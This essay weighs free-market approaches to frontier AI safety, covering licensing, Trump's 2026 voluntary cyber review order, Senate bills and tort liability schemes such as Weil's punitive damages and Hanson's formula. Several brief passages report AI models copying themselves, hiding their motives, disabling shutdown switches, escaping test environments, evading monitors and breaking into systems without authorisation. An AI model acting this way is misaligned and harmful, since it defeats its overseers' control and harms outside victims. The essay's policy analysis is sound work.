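John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, set out much of the case against government approval on a Cato Institute podcast, when the host asked him what could go wrong with an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He wants anyone who proposes a regulation to document a market failure, show how the rule would fix it, and consider how the regulator might fail. He complained that the economists calling on government to steer AI had not identified a market failure, but their statement was mainly about jobs. Dean Ball has identified one that applies to catastrophes. He argues that a company could not pay for the damage from a $5 trillion cyberattack, so it has too little reason to prevent the attack.

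Cochrane attributes regulatory capture to the industry's costs. A developer may put $100 billion into a model with a "half-life of about six months," while serving one more customer costs very little. Such a company has a motive to welcome rules that keep out rivals who could build cheaply on its ideas. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the industry's warnings as increasingly urgent by mid-September. Cochrane would have predicted this, but so would anyone who thought the executives were frightened.

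Licensing would protect large companies most if it also covered small ones. A few million dollars of testing matters little to a company that spends billions on training, but could be too expensive for a small one. Ordinary start-ups don't train frontier models, so a law that covered only the most capable models would shut few people out at first. But someone has to set the capability threshold, and the companies just above it will lobby over the decision. A newcomer that found a much cheaper way to train a capable model would also have to pay the full cost of licensing just as it began to threaten the incumbents.

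Cochrane's greatest worry is censorship. A chatbot passes knowledge from some people to others, which makes it "catnip for censorship." He expects a regulator who must decide whether a model is safe to begin by asking it who really won the 2020 election. Chinese regulators already test chatbots on politically sensitive questions before companies may offer them to the public. The danger is real wherever a law requires officials to judge whether a model is "safe" without defining the word. It is much smaller if the law limits them to testing something like whether the model can take over a simulated computer network, because that doesn't require political questions. Safety testing is harder to separate from censorship in biology, where the dangerous output is itself information.

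The argument about delay comes from drug regulation. An official who approves a harmful drug gets the blame, but patients who die waiting for a good one rarely know it could have saved them, so officials have a strong incentive to delay. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs reaching the market each year by more than half. Cochrane adds that vague fears led Europe to reject genetically modified food, and the United States to reject nuclear power, for a generation.

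His own figure for how fast models lose value gives a rough estimate of the losses from delay. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application in ten months. A model with a half-life of six months would lose more than two-thirds of its value in that time, but only about 16 percent in 45 days. The loss would be smaller still if officials tested the model while the company was running its own tests.

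The FDA's most famous success came before the 1962 law. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law at the time gave the agency 60 days to object, and Frances Kelsey, the examiner, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. By late 1961 doctors abroad had discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, and it eventually harmed some 10,000 children. A short safety review thus prevented an American disaster without the costs that Peltzman later measured. But Kelsey did not discover the birth defects from the company's data. Her delays kept the drug off the American market until doctors abroad discovered them. Her success also shows how far a determined official can stretch a deadline, a power that officials can use well or badly.

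Cochrane prefers the example of flight. He says that nobody asked a regulator to tell Orville Wright how to set his flaps, and that people fixed the dangers of airplanes as they met them. That was true for about 20 years, until Congress, with the young industry's encouragement, required federal certification of aircraft in 1926. Today no new airliner may carry passengers without it. The example supports waiting for some experience before requiring approval, but early airplane accidents killed a few people at a time.

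### Anthropic and the Department of War

Ball's biggest fear is that security agencies will try to keep frontier AI for themselves. His example in Hyperdimensional is Anthropic's fight with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, and the military came to use its model Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved, but the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

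In late February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic a few days to agree. He threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry. He also threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that the company was a danger to it.

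Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which endangered Anthropic's business with military contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same night. Anthropic sued, and on March 26 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it heard that case.

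The dispute matches Ball's fear only in part, because Hegseth was trying to make a supplier drop its conditions, not to keep Claude from the public. Many conservatives think an elected government should decide how soldiers use their equipment. A libertarian can accept that the department was free to buy elsewhere and still object to a punishment that went far beyond canceling a contract.

Both sides of the licensing debate can cite Anthropic's dispute with Hegseth. Supporters of licensing can point out that the government had no power to license AI models and officials found other ways to pressure the company, so refusing to create that power does not prevent state interference. Opponents can reply that Anthropic would have had much more to lose by saying no if Hegseth's colleagues had also been deciding whether to approve the next version of Claude. A court gave the company some protection,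 partly because Congress had specified in law when officials may use the supply-chain label.

### Why Ball and Cowen want a narrow role now

Ball advises skeptics of state power to "own the issue" before officials do. His goal of "perpetual interference," borrowed from the economist Tyler Cowen, is an odd one for free-market writers. Cowen wants the interference to be "actually somewhat useful from a safety perspective," but also to give governments "the feeling of control."

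Officials' feeling of control matters if they seize power mostly when they are frightened and have no other way to respond. An official who has tested a model and has a contact at the company has less reason to issue an emergency order. On this reasoning, a review could be worthwhile even if it rarely found a problem. Cowen's word "perpetual" also separates him from James Broughel and Kevin Frazier, who would give AI laws an expiry date.

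The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows during emergencies and never fully shrinks back afterward. Ball could cite Higgs to support settling the rules before an emergency, but his opponents could also cite Higgs, because an existing office is the easiest thing to enlarge during an emergency. A reader who agreed with most of Ball's essay raised this objection to the review order that the White House was then preparing. The reader thought that a review regime set up before any catastrophe would itself invite the capture by security agencies that Ball wanted to avoid.

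### Britain's institute

A Conservative government in Britain had already tried something close to what Cowen describes. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the first state AI safety institute in October 2023 and launched it the next month at a summit of governments and AI companies. He argued that the developers were the only people testing their models, that they should not be "marking their own homework," and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He also opposed rushing to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He saw testing as a way for government to learn enough to legislate later. He gave the institute money, researchers and computing power, but no authority to demand a model or block its release.

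Sunak agreed with Hayek's followers that regulators know too little to write good rules, but he treated that ignorance as something government could reduce. His plan's weakness was that it relied on companies to cooperate. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had not given the institute access before release, although they had agreed at the summit to work with governments on testing. By the end of that year, the institute and its American counterpart were testing new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The Labour government that followed Sunak's kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute. A narrow state role therefore survived a change of party without becoming a licensing system, which is modest evidence for Ball and Cowen's view.

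### The order of June 2, 2026

Trump's executive order also created a voluntary review, but put security agencies in charge of it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model."

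A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners," and may work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and the public may get it later than they do. A company that offered the government only two days would still comply with the order.

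Trump said he had put off signing the May draft because he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The article adds that the administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews and dropped the idea. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The final order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit.

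Much of the rest fits Aaron Wildavsky's preference for resilience over prediction. Trump told agencies to strengthen their own networks, set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute patches, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. By June, the House Republican Policy Committee's staff had accepted the main factual claim behind the fear of misuse. The committee's summary (2026) describes models that can find unknown flaws and carry out complex cyber operations "with minimal human input."

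The review's benchmarks cover only hacking, which leaves a large gap. Ball and Broughel both make their clearest exceptions for biology, yet a model that was superb at designing viruses but mediocre at hacking would not be a covered model. The benchmarks also do not measure whether a model would resist its developer's control. The order does not specify what officials should do if a test result alarms them. The Commerce Department gave one answer ten days after the signing, when it used export controls against two of Anthropic's models.

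### Too strong or too weak?

The Cato Institute's case against an FDA-style regulator doesn't apply to a review that companies can decline. But such a review might become stricter over time, and Juan Londono of Cato has warned that each new model would bring harsher treatment.

Kristian Stout, who later defended open-weight models against Ball, took this worry further. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as praising Trump for treating AI as a security matter without demanding "a federal permission slip" for every model. But he thought a review based on secret benchmarks was "exactly the sort of thing that can grow teeth later." He feared that a future administration might use it to pressure developers over lawful content or to slow the release of tools that defenders need, and that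 it could become a bottleneck only the richest companies could get through.

Stout cites the fight over encryption in the 1990s as a precedent. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting the government unlock them. Export rules at the time treated strong encryption as a weapon, so American companies sold weakened versions abroad. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to use this weaker encryption. The export rules support Stout's fear, since a security measure left people less secure for decades. But those rules were compulsory from the start. The Clipper Chip was voluntary, and it never became compulsory because hardly anyone bought it.

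Stout also argued that models get better at finding software flaws gradually, so no single release adds enough risk to justify a federal review. But small improvements can still add up until an amateur could use a model to break into a hospital's computers, and nobody will know which release makes that possible without testing each one.

Other critics thought the order was too weak, because the companies that skip a voluntary review may be the ones that most need it. Anthropic held back Mythos when no law required it to. In Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, responded that he was "not sure every AI company would have been this responsible." A voluntary review can catch mistakes by careful companies, but a developer who is in a hurry, or who already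 suspects the examiners would find a problem, can skip it. Brendan Steinhauser, who helped organize the Tea Party movement and now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Congress should make the reviews mandatory.

Officials can pressure a reluctant company without any such law, as they did with Anthropic, but libertarians have good reason to dislike that even more than a statute. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek argued that people are free only where government acts by rules fixed and announced beforehand, so that they can foresee how officials will use their power. The review does badly by that standard. On August 4, three days after the agencies' deadline, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democrats complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).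 Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reported in October that a framework, apparently the one Trump's order called for, was still unpublished.

Some secrecy makes sense, because developers could train a model to do well on a test they had seen, and a published list of dangerous skills might help attackers. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish the threshold, the deadlines and a way to appeal.

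Public choice economists would also ask whom the testers answer to. The Commerce Department has an AI testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News carried an Associated Press report, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), that the center's staff had been reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Test results are less useful to the public if they pass through the president's staff, and companies that have quarreled with the president have more reason to fear the results.

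### Hawley's bill and Kennedy's switch

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a compulsory evaluation system in September 2025, and Marsha Blackburn co-sponsored their bill. It would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that deployed one without taking part in the program would owe at least $1 million a day.

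The Hawley-Blumenthal tests would cover loss of control as well as misuse, so they would fill the largest gap in Trump's order. A threshold based on computing power also fits Hayek's principles better than a classified one, because a developer can work out in advance whether the law applies. But as training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build dangerous models with less computing power than the bill's threshold.

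Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story. That description fits the testing program better than another provision, which would have the Energy Department draw up options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalization. Ball considers a state monopoly on advanced AI the worst outcome, so he could hardly call the bill modest when it asks officials to consider one. Congress has not enacted the bill. Hawley was still pressing for it in June 2026, saying he supported Trump's order but "would go farther."

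Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana tried a simpler approach on September 16, 2026, when he asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets a single senator stop a bill. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, and the company, not the government, would decide when to use it. Kennedy had in mind a model that improves itself until people can no longer control it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

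Rand Paul of Kentucky, the Senate's best-known libertarian, objected. He said that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements on it, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence and possible safeguards, but Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. The next day Paul told reporters that senators would be "crazy" to impose rules on a whole industry in one day, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). The conservative site Townhall took Paul's side in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026).

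Paul was right about the procedure, because a bill that affects so much of the economy deserves hearings, and its reach would depend on how it defined an advanced model. His example of a doctor's office is less persuasive, because Kennedy meant to put the duty on companies that sell advanced models. A better version of Paul's worry is that hospitals may come to depend on a frontier model and lose it without notice when its developer shuts it down.

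Kennedy's bill avoids most of the standard case against licensing, since it gives no official the power to approve a model, examine its opinions or delay its release. Its main problem is that the switch might not work. A company can already shut down a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot switch off an open-weight model that strangers have downloaded. Models may also resist being shut down. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, about a bipartisan bill with the same aim that summer, notes that AI models have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable a switch. A kill switch might therefore fail in the emergency Kennedy has in mind unless somebody had already tested it on that model.

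### Warner's safety board

On September 29 Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

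Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Ted Cruz shared the safety concerns but objected that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He would prefer a role for "independent judges." He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing number of state AI laws, cited the race with China, and said that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner."

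Cruz had a point about haste, since the bill did not yet have a number. But the alternative he described to the Senate was also unfinished. He was still negotiating that bill, which addressed catastrophic risk, with Majority Leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On September 10, sources had called it the only viable option before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*), but the talks had stalled by the morning of Cruz's objection (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Earlier that month, Kennedy had told Fox News that there was "no appetite in my caucus" to do anything.

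Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching some of the largest stock offerings in history would restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense. He suspected executives of the same self-interest that public choice economists suspect in officials. Trump, who signed a voluntary accord with AI companies that day, justified letting technology leaders regulate themselves by telling reporters "they're outstanding people," which few economists of any school would accept as a basis for policy.

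Cruz's suggestion to involve judges deserves more attention than it got. As Roll Call describes the bill, developers would have to give the board access to their models but would not need its approval. A board that writes enforceable standards might still be able to stop a release. If the board had to persuade a judge first, officials would find it harder to punish a company for its politics or for what its chatbot says. The delay need not be long, because judges rule on search warrants within hours. But the judge would need evidence of what the model can do, and if the only evidence came from the company, the hearing would do little to protect the public.

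## Can lawsuits make developers careful enough?

Many free-market writers prefer courts to regulators. Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury, so a developer could release a model without permission but would have to pay for the harm it did. Nobody would need to predict which models are dangerous, because a court acts after someone gets hurt. A company that expects to pay for accidents will look for the cheapest way to prevent them, and its engineers have the local knowledge that Hayek thought officials could never gather. The industry also has no agency to capture, because each jury is dismissed after its trial.

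This argument assumes that the company can pay and that smaller accidents will come before the largest ones. Neither is certain with frontier AI.

### Negligence, defective products and dynamite

In most injury cases the victim must prove that the defendant was negligent, or not careful enough. Judge Learned Hand turned this test into a formula in 1947. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* restates it as B < PL, meaning that a risky choice is negligent if the burden of avoiding the risk (B) is less than the probability of the loss (P) multiplied by its size (L). The article's first example is the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car that could explode. Ford argued that leaving out an $11 safety feature was not negligent, because fitting it to every car would cost $137 million, more than the harm it would prevent. In 1978 a California jury awarded a badly burned teenager $125 million in punitive damages, which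 a judge cut to $3.5 million.

Product liability applies to companies that sell defective goods. In some states, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and in others, if a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. A product can also be defective because it lacks a proper warning. Courts have traditionally applied these rules to physical goods, so AI companies can argue that the rules don't cover a chatbot because it is a service or a form of speech.

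Strict liability, which Rothbard favored, applies even to a careful defendant. American courts reserve the broadest version for abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that the law should treat frontier AI the same way.

The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most when nobody knows how to make a model safe. A developer that takes every known precaution is not negligent, so if its model still causes a disaster, the victims bear the loss. Under strict liability the developer would pay, so it would have a reason to invent better precautions or delay the release.

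A free-market economist can object that a developer captures only part of the benefit its model creates. If a model helps doctors save lives, most of the benefit goes to the patients. A developer that must also pay for all the harm may therefore hold back products that would leave people better off. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* warns of a similar problem when courts are biased against novel risks, since a new product may bring a new danger and still be safer than the old one. By the mid-1980s, for example, lawsuits had driven nearly every manufacturer of the whooping cough vaccine out of the American market, and in 1986 Congress set up a no-fault fund to pay injured children instead.

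### A company cannot lose more than it has

Dean Ball's example of a developer worth $800 billion and a cyberattack that causes $5 trillion in damage helps measure how far ordinary liability falls short. The probabilities and costs added to his example here are illustrative.

Suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of the attack by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard is worth 0.1 percent of $5 trillion to society, or $5 billion. But the company can lose only the $800 billion it has, so the safeguard is worth only $800 million to its shareholders. If the safeguard costs $2 billion, the company would skip it even though the public would gain from it.

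Changing the legal standard doesn't solve this problem. Skipping the safeguard is already negligent under Hand's formula, because the safeguard costs $2 billion and would prevent $5 billion in expected harm. The victims would win their case but collect at most 16 cents per dollar of damages.

Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning its assets are too small to pay for the harm it could cause. The problem is worse for smaller companies. A start-up worth $5 billion would spend no more than $5 million on the same safeguard. Weil points out in Noema that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to keep it from getting larger.

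The calculation leaves out some reasons for care. Executives value their reputations and their lives, and many shareholders own stock in other companies that a $5 trillion disaster would also damage. Ordinary liability would still give the company a financial reason to buy any safeguard that cost less than $0.8 billion. But it gives the company too little reason to buy more expensive ones, and a rival that skips them can release its model sooner.

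Compulsory insurance would help by putting an insurer's money at stake as well. Weil and the economist Robin Hanson both support it, but they also want courts to make developers pay more for small accidents that could have been much worse.

### Weil's extra damages for warning cases

Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law falls short because victims must prove negligence and because courts tightly limit punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he mainly proposes a form of punitive damages that would make a company sued over a smaller harm also pay for the risk of catastrophe, while it still has the money.

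Suppose the $5 trillion disaster in the example of Ball's company has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year. It would leave $4.2 trillion unpaid, so the expected unpaid harm is $4.2 billion a year. If a smaller accident with the same underlying cause happens about once in ten years, each of these warning cases should carry about $42 billion in extra damages to cover ten years of expected unpaid harm.

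A safeguard that halved the chance of both kinds of accident would save society $2.5 billion a year in expected losses from the disaster. It would also save the company $2.5 billion a year, with $2.1 billion coming from lower expected punitive damages and $0.4 billion from the lower risk of losing everything. The company would therefore have as much reason to prevent the disaster as society does.

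The result depends on the safeguard reducing both risks together. A company could save the same $2.1 billion by halving only the warning cases, for example by training its model to avoid the mistakes people notice, without reducing the chance of disaster. Weil concedes this danger in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He wants courts to award the highest damages for accidents whose prevention would also do the most to prevent a catastrophe. That is sensible in principle, but a judge would need an expert understanding of why the model failed.

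The Constitution is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court presumptively limits punitive damages to ten times the actual damages (Calandrillo 2012). If a warning case did $500 million of harm, a court could normally add at most $5 billion, far short of $42 billion. Calandrillo thinks the limit is arbitrary, and argues that a defendant who has escaped liability before should pay extra even if he did nothing wicked. For example, a burglar who is caught half the time would have to pay double what he stole for burglary to be unprofitable.

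Weil's proposal goes further than Calandrillo's because it would make a company pay for a disaster that has not happened. A 1993 Supreme Court decision gives the proposal some support. The Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in 2007 it ruled that juries may not punish a defendant for injuries to people outside the case, and nearly everyone at risk from a frontier model would be outside the case.

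Even without constitutional limits on punitive damages, courts would have to decide how likely the catastrophe had been. American agencies value a life at $13 million, which puts the deaths of eight billion people at about $104 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would therefore justify $104 billion in punitive damages, and a one-in-a-billion chance only $104 million. Experts' estimates of such probabilities differ by more than this factor of a thousand.

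### Hanson's formula

In *Foom Liability*, Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, says he is less worried than some people about sudden doom. He looks for a policy that people could accept without agreeing on the risk, because it would help a lot if the danger is real and impose little burden if it isn't. "Foom" is slang for an AI system that improves itself so quickly that nobody can keep up. Hanson thinks such a disaster would require many specific steps, so there should be many near misses, such as a system that tries to deceive its owners and gets caught. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, and more for closer ones, they would also take care to avoid the disaster itself.

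He proposes strict liability for certain harms involving AI, with damages set by a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the damages owed and H is the harm the victims suffered. M is a fixed amount greater than zero, and F is a multiplier greater than one. Lawmakers would choose both. N is how many of eight danger signs contributed to the harm:

- The system was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
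- It had a wide scope of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owners monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property from people other than its owners.

Hanson leaves M and F open, so these figures are again illustrations. Suppose M is $10 million, F is 3, and an AI agent breaks into a company and does $10 million of damage. With none of the danger signs, the developer would owe $20 million. With four, it would owe 81 times as much, or $1.62 billion, and with all eight about $131 billion. If the agent showed four signs but did no damage, the developer would still owe $810 million because of M. This matters because a near miss may leave nobody with a large loss to sue over.

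A jury could apply the formula without deciding how likely human extinction was, which makes it easier to use than Weil's. It would also cost little if the skeptics are right, since a developer whose systems never deceive anyone or fight for control would seldom pay the largest multiples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, commented that if this regime were enforced worldwide, "I could see it actually helping." An American statute alone could not ensure worldwide enforcement.

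The formula is less useful against misuse, the danger most free-market writers find convincing. If a terrorist attacked the power grid with a perfectly obedient model, perhaps two of the eight signs would be present. Each sign also triples the bill in this example, so lawyers would fight hard over whether a model's values had changed "greatly". A reply on LessWrong, also called *Foom Liability*, says its author first took the idea for a near-total ban on advanced AI. On reflection, the author preferred the idea to a pause, but wanted the most ambitious laboratories to carry insurance for $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

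### Causes, juries and missing warnings

Victims have to prove that the defendant caused their injury, even under strict liability. Suppose a hacker uses two companies' models and some free software to shut down a hospital. The patients would have to show that a particular model probably made the difference. Either company could reply that the hacker would have succeeded without its model, or that he alone was responsible for the crime. Courts often accept the second defense unless the crime was foreseeable. The best evidence would be the record of what the hacker typed, which the developer holds. If he ran an open-weight model at home, there might be no record.

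Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that he despises the idea of "judges and juries second-guessing the 'algorithmic design' choices of others", and he thinks American tort law is heading that way. Jurors see only the case in which something went wrong, so a risk that looked small beforehand may seem obvious to them. Reid Hastie and Kip Viscusi tested this with a hypothetical railroad accident and concluded that hindsight makes juries poor at setting punitive damages. The law professor Richard Lempert disputed their case for reform in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*.

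Ball's complaint applies to negligence and design-defect cases, but much less to strict liability for dangerous activities. In a dynamite case, for example, the jury decides only whether the defendant's explosion did the damage, not whether he chose a sensible fuse. A libertarian who dislikes amateurs judging software therefore has a reason to prefer strict liability. He could still fairly object to Weil's punitive damages, because someone would have to judge in hindsight how likely a catastrophe had been.

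The most serious weakness of relying on lawsuits is that a catastrophe may come without a smaller accident first. If an AI system behaved well until nobody could stop it, courts would have nothing to punish beforehand, and there might be no courts afterward. Weil wrote *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) in reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, three researchers who saw tort law mostly as a "gap-filler" until an agency could regulate frontier AI. Weil answers that liability directly addresses the core problem, that developers impose risks on other people. He is right about the problem, but liability can make developers pay only for risks that show up in smaller cases, and the three researchers have the better argument about the rest.

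The events of 2026 make a lack of warnings look less likely. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models misbehaved, some by escaping from test environments or trying to get around monitors. Most of those investigated so far had caused no known harm outside the companies. Under current law nobody could collect much for them, so they give developers little financial reason to change. Hanson's formula would give developers more reason, because of M, but it would also give a company a strong motive to keep quiet about a near miss that only its own staff had noticed.

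### The RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act

Two Republican senators have proposed bills that would change AI liability in opposite directions, though Congress has enacted neither. In June 2025 Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published information about their models. That September Josh Hawley joined Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, in proposing the AI LEAD Act, which would make developers easier to sue.

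The RISE Act covers AI tools that professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use to serve clients. If a tool made a mistake that harmed a client, the professional would remain responsible for using it carelessly, but the client could not sue the developer. To qualify for this protection, a developer would have to publish a description of the model's abilities and limits, along with the main instructions that shape its behavior, and keep both up to date. It could withhold trade secrets unrelated to safety. A developer that acted recklessly or committed fraud would lose the protection.

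The AI LEAD Act would define AI systems as products, so plaintiffs would no longer have to win that argument in each state. Injured people and state attorneys general could sue in federal court over a defective design or a missing warning. Developers could not use their terms of service to escape liability, and states could keep stricter laws.

| | RISE Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lummis | Durbin and Hawley |
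| Effect on developers | Immunity from some claims, in return for disclosure | Federal product liability |
| Main cases covered | Errors in tools that professionals use | Harm from AI systems generally |
| Who decides what was safe enough | The professional, at his own risk | Judges and juries |

Ball's objection to juries second-guessing design and the concern about new products in the Cato article both apply directly to the AI LEAD Act. Lummis's approach avoids both problems within its narrow field. Doctors can check an AI tool's advice and already carry insurance against their own mistakes, so it makes some sense to leave the responsibility with them.

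But people who believe in free markets have reasons to doubt immunity for developers. It takes away a client's existing right to sue them, and a public choice economist would expect every industry to want the same protection. Granting immunity in exchange for disclosure is reasonable only if doctors and lawyers can understand what developers publish.

Neither bill would do much about catastrophes. The RISE Act would not change the claim of a hospital that lost power in a cyberattack, because the hospital is not the client of a professional who used the attacker's model. The AI LEAD Act might help the hospital sue, but Ball's $800 billion company still could not pay $5 trillion.

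### Florida and eight other states against OpenAI

State attorneys general are acting without waiting for Congress. On June 1, 2026, James Uthmeier, Florida's Republican attorney general, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and addicted children. It makes ten claims, including negligence, strict liability for a defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. Four rely on a consumer protection law that allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. According to the complaint, ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If a court counted one willful violation for each of a million users, the penalties could reach $10 billion.

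Florida was careful to rely only on state law. In September a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

On October 14, eight more states filed their own suits against OpenAI. Seven of them (Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Montana and Idaho) have Republican attorneys general, and Arizona does not, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The same article notes that 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. The potential cost is substantial even for a company the size of OpenAI. The suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

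Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, based part of her case on Altman's remark to Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. She replied, "We refuse to accept that" (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Taken literally, her standard would also forbid cars. Even under Hand's formula, some accidents are acceptable because preventing them would cost more than the harm. Her better point is that children should not bear the risk while a company races to be first.

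Catastrophic risk is a small part of these suits. Florida raises it in its defective design claim, arguing that Altman and the company released ChatGPT even though they had said it could lead to "the extinction of humanity". The argument is weak as product liability because a plaintiff must connect the defect to an actual injury, and the risk of extinction has not yet injured anyone in Florida.

The suits are also poor warning cases in Weil's sense. A large award over a teenager's suicide would push OpenAI to improve how ChatGPT talks to unhappy teenagers, but it would do little to stop an agent from breaking into a power company. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July is much closer to the danger Weil has in mind, but its direct victim was another technology company, not a family whose loss would move a jury.

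Florida raised the rogue agents on September 28, when Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction. The injunction would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, as Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe*. The motion cites the Hugging Face breach, attempted hacks of American government websites and an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health data portal. Much of this evidence came from OpenAI's own disclosures, so other companies may conclude it is safer to disclose less.

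Some of the October suits similarly seek to restrict self-improving models unless developers can show the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

These requests give up most of what free-market writers like about lawsuits. An order against new models would take effect before those models had caused any harm, and a judge in Highlands County would have to decide which guardrails were good enough. That is a licensing decision, and the judge would make it without an agency's technical staff. Economists who worry about the motives of regulators should also worry about attorneys general, who are mostly elected and can win attention by suing an unpopular company. In 1998 tobacco companies settled with 46 states for more than $200 billion and accepted advertising limits that Congress had never passed. Many libertarians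 condemned the settlement as regulation by lawsuit.

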